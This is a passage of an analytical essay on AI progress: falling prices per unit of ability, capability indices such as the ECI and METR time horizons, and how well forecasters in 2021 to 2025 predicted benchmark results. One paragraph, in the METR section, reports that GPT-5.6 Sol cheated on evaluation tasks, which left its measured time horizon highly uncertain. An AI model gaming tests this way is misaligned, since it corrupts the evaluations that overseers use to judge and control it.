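| Token at a fixed ability, whole market (Zhu) | January 2025 to July 2026 | 1.4× to 2.4× |

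The middle two rows are the best guide to how cheaply someone could get a particular job done. The last row is closer to what happened to posted prices in general, although it weights every listing equally, regardless of how many people used it.

### Cheaper models and cheaper computing

The price of an answer is roughly a product of four things:

price of an answer = tokens per answer × FLOP per token × cost per FLOP × seller's markup

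Only the cost per FLOP is a price of computing. A smaller or better-trained model can reduce the first two factors on the same chip, and competition can reduce the last. Clubic's *L'IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* attributes the lower cost to distillation and quantisation, which stores a model's parameters in fewer bits to save memory.

Little of the fall needs to come from chips, as GPT-5.6 Luna shows. Artificial Analysis (2026) lists its launch price as $6 per million output tokens. Latent Space (2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price by 80% about three weeks later, which would make it $1.20. Even at the lower price, four hundredths of a cent pays for only about 330 tokens, so Luna can't have reasoned at much length on an average exam question. The cut made the same model five times cheaper in a day. OpenAI linked it to more efficient systems, but outsiders can't tell how much of it came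 from accepting a lower profit margin.

Chip performance per dollar has recently improved by about 1.5× a year. If the cost per FLOP fell at that rate, it would account for about 16%, on a logarithmic scale, of a thirteenfold annual fall in the price of a given level of ability. The price of computing and the price of ability can even move in opposite directions. H100 rental prices rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, while on the 13× trend, the price of a given level of ability would have fallen by almost two-thirds over those five months.

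Quoting 13× as the yearly fall in the price of computing therefore leads to large errors. If chips improve by 1.5× a year, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $67 million a year later, using the same number of FLOP. A 13× fall would put the cost below $8 million.

### Whether anyone expected these prices

Cotra's model and the superforecasters' answers about its inputs did not include the price of an answer at a fixed score. Cotra's inputs imply that the cost of training a model of fixed ability would fall by about 1.6× to 1.9× a year. That is far slower than 13×, but the two rates are not comparable because Cotra's is for training. *The Price of Progress* and Zhu do not compare the fall in the price of an answer with an earlier forecast, and without one, we cannot test the claim that it fell "faster than expected".

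Comparing prices with past trends is a weaker test, and it gives the opposite result. Someone who extended Epoch AI's 50× or 200× trend from early 2025 would have expected token prices to keep falling that fast. Zhu found that the lowest price per token for models above two fixed levels of ability fell by only about 1.6× and 2.3× a year up to July 2026. Those levels weren't new when his data began, and prices tend to fall more slowly for older levels, so the comparison probably exaggerates the slowdown.

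According to Clubic, the research firm Gartner expects the cost of running a process built on AI agents to rise more than fivefold by 2028, even as models become more efficient, because agents make many requests for each task.

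## How fast measured ability has grown

Studies of efficiency and price measure how much computing or money it takes to reach a fixed level of ability. To measure how fast ability itself grows, researchers need a scale that stays useful longer than any single test. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such scale, which links many tests statistically. METR uses another, which rates tasks by how long they take people to complete.

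### One scale from many tests

The ECI grew out of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model an ability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. A model's expected score is then

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, a model at 140 would score 12%, one at 160 would score 88% and one at 170 would score 98%. A computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best fit all the scores at once. Two models can therefore be placed on the same scale even if they haven't taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link those tests.

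The scale's units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and it runs some tests itself because developers may publish only favourable scores. In theory, a ten-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* objects that, as with IQ, the size of the steps depends on modelling assumptions. If the upper part of the scale is stretched, steady progress will look like acceleration.

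Estimates also become less precise near the top of a test. In a simplified version of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would place a model at 161.6, give or take about 0.75 points, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4 points.

### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The analysts kept only the 17 that had the highest score when they came out and fitted two joined straight lines to those scores. The fit was best with the break on 8 April 2024. The highest score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is about 85% faster.

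These estimates are imprecise because they rest on only seventeen data points. The 90% interval is 1.3× to 3.1× for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The analysts also resampled the data 2,000 times and compared a two-line fit with a single line, using two standard criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two-line fit scored better in 90% of the resamples on one criterion and about 80% on the other. This is decent evidence of a break, though the analysts didn't test whether smooth exponential growth would explain the data instead.

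A later analysis, published by Epoch AI in September 2026, separates models by whether they use reasoning. It found that the record had risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The 6-point figure depends heavily on one year in which the record barely rose. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the record was 126.5 at the end of February 2024. Over the next twelve months, the record for models without reasoning rose by 11 points, not far below the 14-point rate. So reasoning probably doesn't explain the whole speed-up.

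The estimated break also comes before the first reasoning models, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because two joined lines can't represent a sudden jump. A jump in September would shift the estimated date earlier.

Progress didn't speed up on every measure, either. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of ability and tested how well each predicted later results. Progress had sped up on the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics tests. Two separate lines fitted those three best, with reasoning models starting higher and improving two to three times as fast as other models. On WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to write working code without outside tools, a single straight line fitted best.

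WeirdML had only about twelve months of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would have been hard to detect. But the three measures that sped up lean towards mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers. Developers can therefore train models on those subjects by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results. Models may not have improved at the same pace on tasks that are harder to check, such as writing a good legal brief.

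### Where the models of 2026 fall

The record-setting models of 2026 have stayed close to the 14-point line:

| Model | Release in 2026 | ECI | Trend on that date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 166 | 165–166 |

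The first four models are weak evidence that the trend held, because the analysts used their scores to draw the trend line. GPT-6 Astra does test the trend, because its score came later. No model set a new record between June and the end of August, but Astra then brought the record back to the trend. If the pre-2024 rate of 8.3 points a year had continued, the record in September 2026 would have been about 148, and it would not have reached Astra's score until late 2028.

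An analysis listed on Epoch AI's *Alexander Barry* page gives Astra a record 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below the 167 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

In November 2026, Epoch AI began calculating the index with a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity, with a probability attached. The old method searched for a single best fit. Epoch AI says on its *Publications* page that it made the change to get better-justified uncertainty estimates and to compare models directly. Direct comparison is useful because the leading models' scores are close. In September, Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall, while the 90% interval for a leading model that year typically extended about three points either side. The 14-point trend comes from the older version of the index.

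*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), by outside researchers, uses a Bayesian model to estimate four kinds of ability instead of one. The best language models had passed every human group on scientific knowledge, though this may reflect recall more than the ability to do science. They were just reaching the level of a skilled generalist on agent work and were still behind human experts on fluid reasoning. Four of the ten runs of the Bayesian model settled on a slightly different solution, which moved the projected dates for language models overtaking people by a few months to years.

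Epoch AI has since recorded a best score of 173, according to its *GPT-5.1* page. The September trend implied a score of about 168 for mid-November, with a 90% interval from 164 to 174, so 173 is high but within that interval. Part of the difference may come from a change in the scale, since GPT-5.1's score has risen from 149.6 to 151.

A score of 173 is more than 20 points above the pre-2024 trend, because growth has since been nearly twice as fast, but it is close to what forecasters expected in 2026, when they had already seen the speed-up. In April, traders in Manifold's play-money market *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* thought the year's top score would most likely be between 170 and 175, with a median forecast of about 174.

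### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon has a more natural unit than the ECI. METR collects tasks, mostly in software, and times skilled people doing them, or estimates the time where it has no recording. It then runs each model on the tasks and fits a curve relating the chance of success to the human time:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is how long the task takes a person, s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the chance of success is one half.

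A model with a two-hour horizon and an s of 0.6 should succeed on 86% of tasks that take a person 15 minutes and 14% of those that take 16 hours. Its 80% horizon is only about 24 minutes, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean the model is reliable on two-hour tasks. The two hours refer to how long a task takes a person, not how long the model runs.

On METR's original set of tasks, the horizon rose from about two seconds for GPT-2 to 5.4 minutes for GPT-4, 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. METR first estimated that horizons doubled about every seven months, which means they grew about 3.3-fold a year.

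In January 2026, METR published *Time Horizon 1.1*, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. Its estimate of the doubling time depends on how far back the data go:

| Data starting in | Doubling time | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6× |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9× |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing about tenfold a year and predicts that growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of spending on compute. Later estimates were closer to eightfold a year, which means doubling every four months. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% horizon, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months.

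### Start dates, end dates and tasks

Slow progress in the year after GPT-4 explains much of the difference between trend lines with different start dates. On the original tasks, the record rose only from 5.4 minutes in March 2023 to 8.6 minutes that November, and then stayed there until June 2024. A trend line that begins in 2024 leaves out most of that period.

The doubling time also depends on the end date chosen. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a horizon of 162 minutes, on 19 November 2025, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, at 289 minutes, five days later. The table shows the doubling time between pairs of models, calculated from METR's original results as Epoch AI lists them.

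| Starting model | To GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | To Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 6.0 months | 5.7 months |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 6.6 months | 5.6 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 5.5 months | 4.3 months |
| o1 (December 2024) | 5.4 months | 3.9 months |

A fitted line is less sensitive to measurement error than a comparison of two models, but the error still matters when the period is short. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5's time horizon ran from 1.8 to 20 hours. Extending the seven-month doubling trend from Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives about 2.3 hours for November 2025. That is within the interval, so the Opus 4.5 result on its own didn't show that the old trend had ended.

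Changing the tasks also made progress look faster. The new set lowered GPT-4's horizon from 5.4 minutes to about 3.5 and raised GPT-5's from 137 minutes to 214, which shortened the doubling time between the two models from 6.2 months to 4.9. The newer tasks may well be the better measure, but METR's old doubling time of seven months and its new one of 89 days are based on different tasks as well as different years.

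There is still good evidence of a speed-up. Epoch AI found one of about 40% from October 2024 on the original tasks, and its 2026 study found one on the new set. The two scales also agree fairly well. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of five points went with roughly one doubling of the time horizon. At that exchange rate, 8.3 points a year is a doubling every 7.2 months and 15.5 points is one every 3.9 months, close to METR's original estimate and the later readings. (The two aren't independent, since both measure many of the same models and lean towards programming.)

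### The top of METR's scale

METR's tasks are now too short to measure the best models reliably. Globaia, a science-communication group, reports that the longest horizon had reached roughly 17 hours by April 2026, and that METR considers measurements above 16 hours less reliable. Few of its tasks take people that long. If a model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, METR has to extrapolate to estimate the task length at which its success would fall to 50%. Still, the old seven-month trend would have given a horizon of under four hours for April 2026, so the best model was probably well ahead of the trend even if 17 hours is a substantial overestimate.

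In March 2026, METR corrected its statistical method, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction is about a third of a doubling, or one month of progress at the 89-day rate, so the correction hardly affects the trend.

How METR treats cheating affects its estimates far more. In June 2026, its estimates of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to about 270, depending on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated. That gap is 4.6 doublings, or a year and a half of progress at four months per doubling. METR did not consider the figures robust. The time horizon can no longer show whether ability in mid-2026 was growing faster or slower than before.

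According to Globaia, METR published an assessment of Anthropic's research on 5 November 2026 and estimated that progress there had about doubled. The estimate is a judgement about the pace of work at one company, based partly on unreleased models and on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so it doesn't extend the time-horizon series. METR warned that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

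### Benchmarks and finished work

Models with high scores are not yet acceptable substitutes for staff. In November 2026, Kelly Hong of Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. They included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest-scoring models on the ECI. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee.

The test continues an idea that another staff member had tried on his own job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* proposes choosing tasks that people regularly do at work, judging how well models do them, and repeating the exercise as models improve. The judging is subjective and the tasks come from one research organisation, so a model's failure on them doesn't show that models would fail in a call centre. But developers can't easily train for such a test, and the judges can reject work for flaws that an automatic marker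 would miss.

Tests on freelance projects show similar results with more data. The Remote Labor Index, built by the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, uses jobs such as architecture, video editing and data analysis from online platforms. Human judges compare the model's work with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects where the model's work is at least as good. HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* reports that the best agent scored 2.5% when the index launched in late 2025, and that the figure was still below 5% after six months. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the newest models as completing "substantially more" projects than their predecessors. Both can be true, because a score of 2.5% can double and still leave the model's work worse than the professional's on 95%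 of projects.

Scores for whole projects can stay low while a model improves a great deal. Imagine a job with 20 requirements, all of which the client insists on, where the model's chance of meeting each one is independent of the others:

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Going from 80% to 90% would be a large gain on a benchmark that gives partial credit, but the client would still reject nearly nine jobs in ten. A low completion rate today is also poor evidence that the rate will stay low, because most of the rise in completed jobs comes from the last few percentage points.

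The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes failures of this kind. Claude Fable 5 did best but fully solved only 3% of the 91 office tasks. Weaker models overlooked files or produced unusable work, while stronger ones met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. The stronger models' mistakes are harder for a customer to spot, so someone still has to check the work carefully, which takes up some of the time the model was meant to save.

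## Forecasts made in 2021 and 2022

Much of the evidence that language models have exceeded written forecasts comes from two competitions, one begun in 2021 and one held in 2022. Skilled forecasters gave probabilities in both, so we can check how unlikely they thought the actual results were. A third, larger set of forecasts from the same years showed no general tendency to underestimate progress.

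### The Hypermind contest

In August 2021, Steinhardt's research group asked people on Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy, to predict the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks. The deadlines were 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. These were the results for the first year:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Problems from school mathematics contests | 12.7% | 50.3% |
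| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | Labelling images that someone has altered to fool the program | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The results for MATH and MMLU were above the forecasters' 90% intervals. The other two results were within the intervals, though the forecasters had expected more progress on the robustness test than occurred. Even a well-calibrated group would miss two or more of four results about 5% of the time, so the number of misses matters less than their size.

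The best score on MATH in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points in a year, but it rose by 43. According to Planned Obsolescence, a blog by Cotra and the journalist Kelsey Piper, the forecasters had thought a score above 20% extremely unlikely. They expected the best score on MMLU to rise by about 13 points, and it rose by 23.5.

But the MATH result also depended on a single day. Google published Minerva, the model that broke the record, on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. The previous record was about 7%, so if the deadline had been a day earlier, the forecasters would have been slightly too optimistic.

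Their forecasts for later years were also too low, so bad luck with the date wasn't the main problem. They expected 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, but Minerva had nearly reached the 2025 figure three years early. The record was 69.6% in June 2023. The answer for the start of 2025 was 94.8% in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, a question Matthew Barnett opened on Metaculus in December 2021.

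The contest's small prizes and the limits of its website may have made the forecasts worse. Each benchmark had a prize pool of $5,000 for all four years, shared among 60 to 70 people, so the average payout was about $20 per person for each question. The website also limited how wide a distribution people could enter. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that a better interface would have brought the MMLU result inside his 90% interval. He was 90% sure that the MATH result would still have fallen outside his interval.

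As another check, Steinhardt paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 to predict MATH scores without any limit on the distribution. Minerva's score in 2022 was already around the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

Machine-learning researchers might have made even worse forecasts, but hardly any of them wrote down a number. Steinhardt was surprised in 2021 by how bold the forecasters were, and wasn't sure his own range for 2025 would have included 50%. He believed he expected faster progress than most of his colleagues did. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

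### The second year

In July 2022, with Minerva's result known, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023 in *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. He and the forecasters on Metaculus had similar medians, while those on Hypermind were more cautious:

| | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Hypermind median, July 2022 | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median, July 2022 | 74% | About 83% |
| Result, June 2023 | 69.6% | 86.4% |

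Steinhardt scored all of these forecasts in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his own forecast and the MMLU result at the 66th. Both forecasts were good, and he judged Metaculus's slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned at the time that Hypermind's MMLU forecast looked too low, because combining the strengths of two existing models would have given 74.2%.

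So the people who underestimated progress in the first year didn't necessarily do so in the second, and the choice of forecasters mattered a great deal. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites Steinhardt's 2023 article for the claim that experts had underestimated progress even more than forecasters, but Steinhardt described this as his impression from the year before and said the new results had reversed it. He had based that impression on hallway conversations, whereas in the second year he could compare written predictions.

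The accuracy of the MATH forecast also depended on the rules. The researchers who scored 69.6% had another method that scored about ten points higher, but it used training data that the question didn't allow. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code scored 84.3%, but someone who had helped build the test objected that the contests its problems came from ban calculators. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the middle half of the last forecast for June 2023 ran from 70.7% to 79.5%. That was slightly too high under the strict rules, and would have been about right or a little low under looser ones.

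### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 169 participants in XPT, whose superforecasters underestimated spending on training, also forecast what models would be able to do. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process that rewarded people for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts. Participants first made predictions alone, then joined separate groups for superforecasters and experts. The organisers later merged these groups so that superforecasters and experts could debate, and participants revised their forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

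The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to four outcomes in AI:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
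| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For the first three, the figures are presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the one that models reached.

The experts' forecasts on the benchmarks weren't bad. Events that a forecaster gives a 25% chance should happen one time in four, and the experts gave close to even odds on QuALITY. They did much worse on the Olympiad question. AI systems reached gold level in July 2025, which gives the experts a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, where 1 is the worst possible score.

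In the first stage, the superforecasters thought there was only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would exceed 55%, and Minerva reached 50.3% at about the time they were answering. Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better partly because they had heard about Minerva. If so, some of the superforecasters' error came from outdated information, as it did on the price of computing. Later in the tournament, at least one participant cited the Hypermind results as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

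Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that after months of discussion, neither group had materially changed the other's views on long-term threats. One superforecaster complained that the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions.

Both groups were too optimistic about some other technologies, so their low forecasts for AI can't be put down to general pessimism about technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the real figure was about 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper than it turned out to be.

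Across all 38 resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters beat neither the extended trend nor a simple prediction of no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but still didn't beat the trend. These results are of little use for judging forecasts about AI in particular, because many of the questions were about climate technology or nuclear and biological weapons. Some were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and others were about quantities that change slowly. Simple rules do well on both kinds of question, but predicting no change would have been very inaccurate for MATH.

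### A tournament with no overall bias

The grantmaker Open Philanthropy commissioned a much broader set of AI forecasts from Metaculus in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked whether the forecasts had been too high or too low.

For each question, he found the percentile of the forecast distribution at which the true answer fell. If forecasters are unbiased and well calibrated, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100. If they underestimate progress, too many answers fall near the top. Across all the questions, Prieto found no significant departure from an even spread. But the picture changed when he separated the questions by type:

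| Type of question | Example | Forecasts of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Best score on a text or image test | Too low |
| Computing | Best GPU performance per dollar | Too high |
| Publications | Number of new papers in a branch of machine learning | Too high |
| Economic indicators | Market value of technology companies | Slightly too high, but within chance |

Errors in opposite directions therefore cancelled out, which is why the forecasts showed no overall bias. This isn't evidence that forecasters had judged benchmarks well, and the benchmark questions alone lead to the same conclusion as Hypermind and XPT.

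The computing result is more surprising, since XPT's superforecasters had underestimated how much computing a dollar would buy. The two findings may not conflict, because Prieto's category also includes the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers. Many of those machines run scientific simulations, and some of the fastest have no GPUs. Prieto doesn't say how the forecasts did on price-performance alone. He is also doubtful about the publication counts, which over six months may depend more on conference dates than on how fast the field is growing.

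These forecasts were unbiased but scored poorly. About 70% did better than spreading the probability evenly over the allowed range, but the average score for the whole set was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on Metaculus (higher is better). When forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be badly wrong. More answers fell below the forecasts' 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th, although well-calibrated forecasts would have had four times as many in the second range as in the first. Forecasts with a longer horizon weren't noticeably worse, and questions with more forecasters didn't get better forecasts.

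Prieto also found no bias in an earlier Metaculus series from late 2019 and early 2020, in which top forecasters and AI safety experts answered 34 questions that had since resolved. A July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions found weak signs that people expected too much progress. But most of the tournament's questions came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they don't show how forecasters did in the years when models improved fastest.

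### Why the forecasts for language models were low

Some people discount these forecasts because the forecasters hadn't seen ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, a month after XPT ended. One commenter discussing *The case for AGI by 2030* gives this as a reason to put little weight on the superforecasters' views of advanced AI. It's a good reason not to rely on old forecasts today, but it doesn't explain the errors well, since every forecast is made before its outcome and the worst miss on MATH happened five months before ChatGPT appeared.

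Secrecy explains a little more of the forecasting error. One person who entered both competitions said online that they had skipped the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The other forecasters were therefore predicting a score that a few people already knew.

Another explanation is that forecasters ignored scaling, the gains that come from larger models and more training. This fits the MMLU results better than the MATH results. GPT-4 set the 2023 record on MMLU without special training for the test or new prompting methods, and Steinhardt attributes the gain mainly to scale. But on MATH, the largest version of Minerva scored only 7 points higher than a version with about a ninth as many parameters, so model size alone probably explains a small part of the 43-point rise.

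New methods accounted for much of the remaining improvement. Google's researchers trained Minerva on a large collection of mathematical text, prompted it to write out its reasoning step by step, and had it answer each question many times and choose the most common answer. The effects of scale and the new methods can't be cleanly separated, because step-by-step reasoning may work well only in a large model. "Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" had argued in 2021 that, if trends continued, scale alone wouldn't be enough and the field would need better algorithms. That was largely right, but the new methods arrived within eighteen months.

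The following year's gain on MATH was more evenly divided. Steinhardt's rough breakdown of about 18 points is:

| Change from Minerva to the GPT-4 version | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and training data | +4 |
| Larger model | +5 |
| More training data | +2 |
| Training the model on its own successful step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| Less specialised mathematical text | −1 |

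These are guesses, but he had listed most of the sources of improvement in advance, which makes them more credible than an explanation invented afterwards. The main thing he left out was that larger models would usually be trained on more data too.

Forecasters in 2021 also had very little to extrapolate from. Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* argues that extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that models can already partly do, but badly for tasks they can hardly do at all. MATH, with a score of 6.9%, clearly belonged to the second group. Large early jumps are common on new benchmarks, and one commenter on the contest pointed out that scores on Lambada, an older language test, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year. Given that precedent, a forecaster could reasonably have given a score of 50% on MATH a small but real chance. The commenter admitted that this was hindsight.

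Superforecasters may also have been the wrong people to ask. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) argues that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions, and the commenter who discounted the 2022 forecasts noted that organisers had selected superforecasters for their skill at predicting political events. The XPT results give this some support, since the experts assigned a higher probability than the superforecasters to each of the four AI outcomes. But Steinhardt ranked the Metaculus crowd, which anyone could join, above both groups.

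### One surprise or several

The strength of this evidence depends on how many separate surprises there were. If XPT's four AI questions were independent, we could multiply the probabilities, which would give all four outcomes together a chance of about 1 in 32,000 for the superforecasters and 1 in 500 for the experts. If the same underlying progress decided all four, the joint probability could be as high as the lowest single one, about 1 in 43 for the superforecasters and 1 in 12 for the experts. The superforecasters' errors would then look like one important mistake rather than four separate ones.

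The questions plainly weren't independent, since the breakthrough on the mathematics test also brought better results on part of MMLU. A third of MMLU's subjects are in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, and Minerva scored about 75% on those, compared with 55% for Chinchilla, which held the overall record. Steinhardt calculated that combining Minerva's scores in those subjects with Chinchilla's in the rest would have raised the MMLU record by 6.7 points.

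Statisticians have a simple formula for how much information related questions contain. If every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, then n questions tell us as much about the average error as this number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If the errors on XPT's four questions have a correlation of 0.5, the questions provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. The formula also weakens the opposing evidence from Prieto's 69 questions. If their errors had a correlation of just 0.1, they would provide as much evidence as about nine independent questions, and a test on nine questions could easily miss a real bias. The true correlations are unknown, but they are probably higher between two benchmarks than between, say, a benchmark and a company's market value.

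The causes of the misses are a better guide to how many separate surprises there were than the number of benchmarks. In June 2022, Minerva held the record on MATH, mainly because of mathematical training and step-by-step reasoning, while Chinchilla, built by a different team, held the record on MMLU because of a better balance between model size and training data. Those two misses should therefore count as more than one surprise. In 2023, GPT-4 held the record on MMLU and a specially trained version of it held the record on MATH, so missing both would have been much closer to a single error. The Olympiad result came two years later, from a newer generation of models, and is the best candidate for a separate surprise, although forecasters who had underestimated mathematical reasoning in 2022 were likely to underestimate it there too.

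## Forecasts made since 2025

Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 had seen little of how fast language models could improve. By the start of 2025, ChatGPT was two years old, and forecasters could look up which earlier forecasts had failed and by how much. They could correct for those errors, though they might also overcorrect.

### The survey for 2025

Around the end of 2024, AI Digest, a publication about AI progress, asked people to forecast the year ahead. Epoch AI later reviewed the answers from all 421 participants. Most had heard of the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or posts on X. About three-quarters said they had professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outdo people at every task by 2030, so this group was more inclined than most to expect fast progress.

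OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open. The starting scores below include it.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing problems in real software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
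| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very difficult mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Epoch AI's reviewer judged the forecasts good except on Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. When he wrote that, the OSWorld result stood at 66.3%. It was later corrected to 72.6%, which makes the OSWorld forecast look worse. Respondents expected the OSWorld score to rise by 35.5 points, and it rose by 48. They expected a rise of 16 points on SWE-bench Verified, where the actual rise was 9.

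A few dozen people explained their Cybench forecasts. Some thought the test was hard and didn't extend the existing trend. Others expected companies not to publicize high scores, because a model that wins hacking contests might attract unwelcome scrutiny. For SWE-bench Verified, many expected companies to train specifically for the test and scores to rise quickly to about 90%. Both arguments were sensible, but neither led to an accurate forecast.

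The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly exact, but this was partly luck. People who answered before o3 gave a median about 30% below the eventual result, while those who answered afterwards gave one about 10% above it. The second group was also relying on the 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 from its own tests, and Epoch AI later measured no more than 18.7%. Two other results are less reliable than they look. The RE-Bench score covers only five of the seven tasks and leaves out two of the strongest models of late 2025, and OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July.

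The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its official ratings of the dangers its models pose. Respondents gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Many doubted that models could give a novice meaningful help with such a weapon. All three ratings rose, giving the forecasts an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

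### Revenue and public attention

The largest miss in proportion to the outcome on the low side was about money. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. (Annualised revenue is the current rate of sales projected over a full year.)

Part of the error came from an outdated starting figure. The survey gave combined revenue as $4.7 billion, using a number for OpenAI from August 2024. By the end of that year, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached about $6.4 billion. The $16 billion forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, still more than a quarter too low. Revenue grew about 4.8-fold, while many respondents had assumed it would double or triple.

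But respondents overestimated how much public concern would grow. At the end of 2024, around 0.4% of Americans named computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The median respondent expected that share to be 2% at the end of 2025, but it was about 0.6%.

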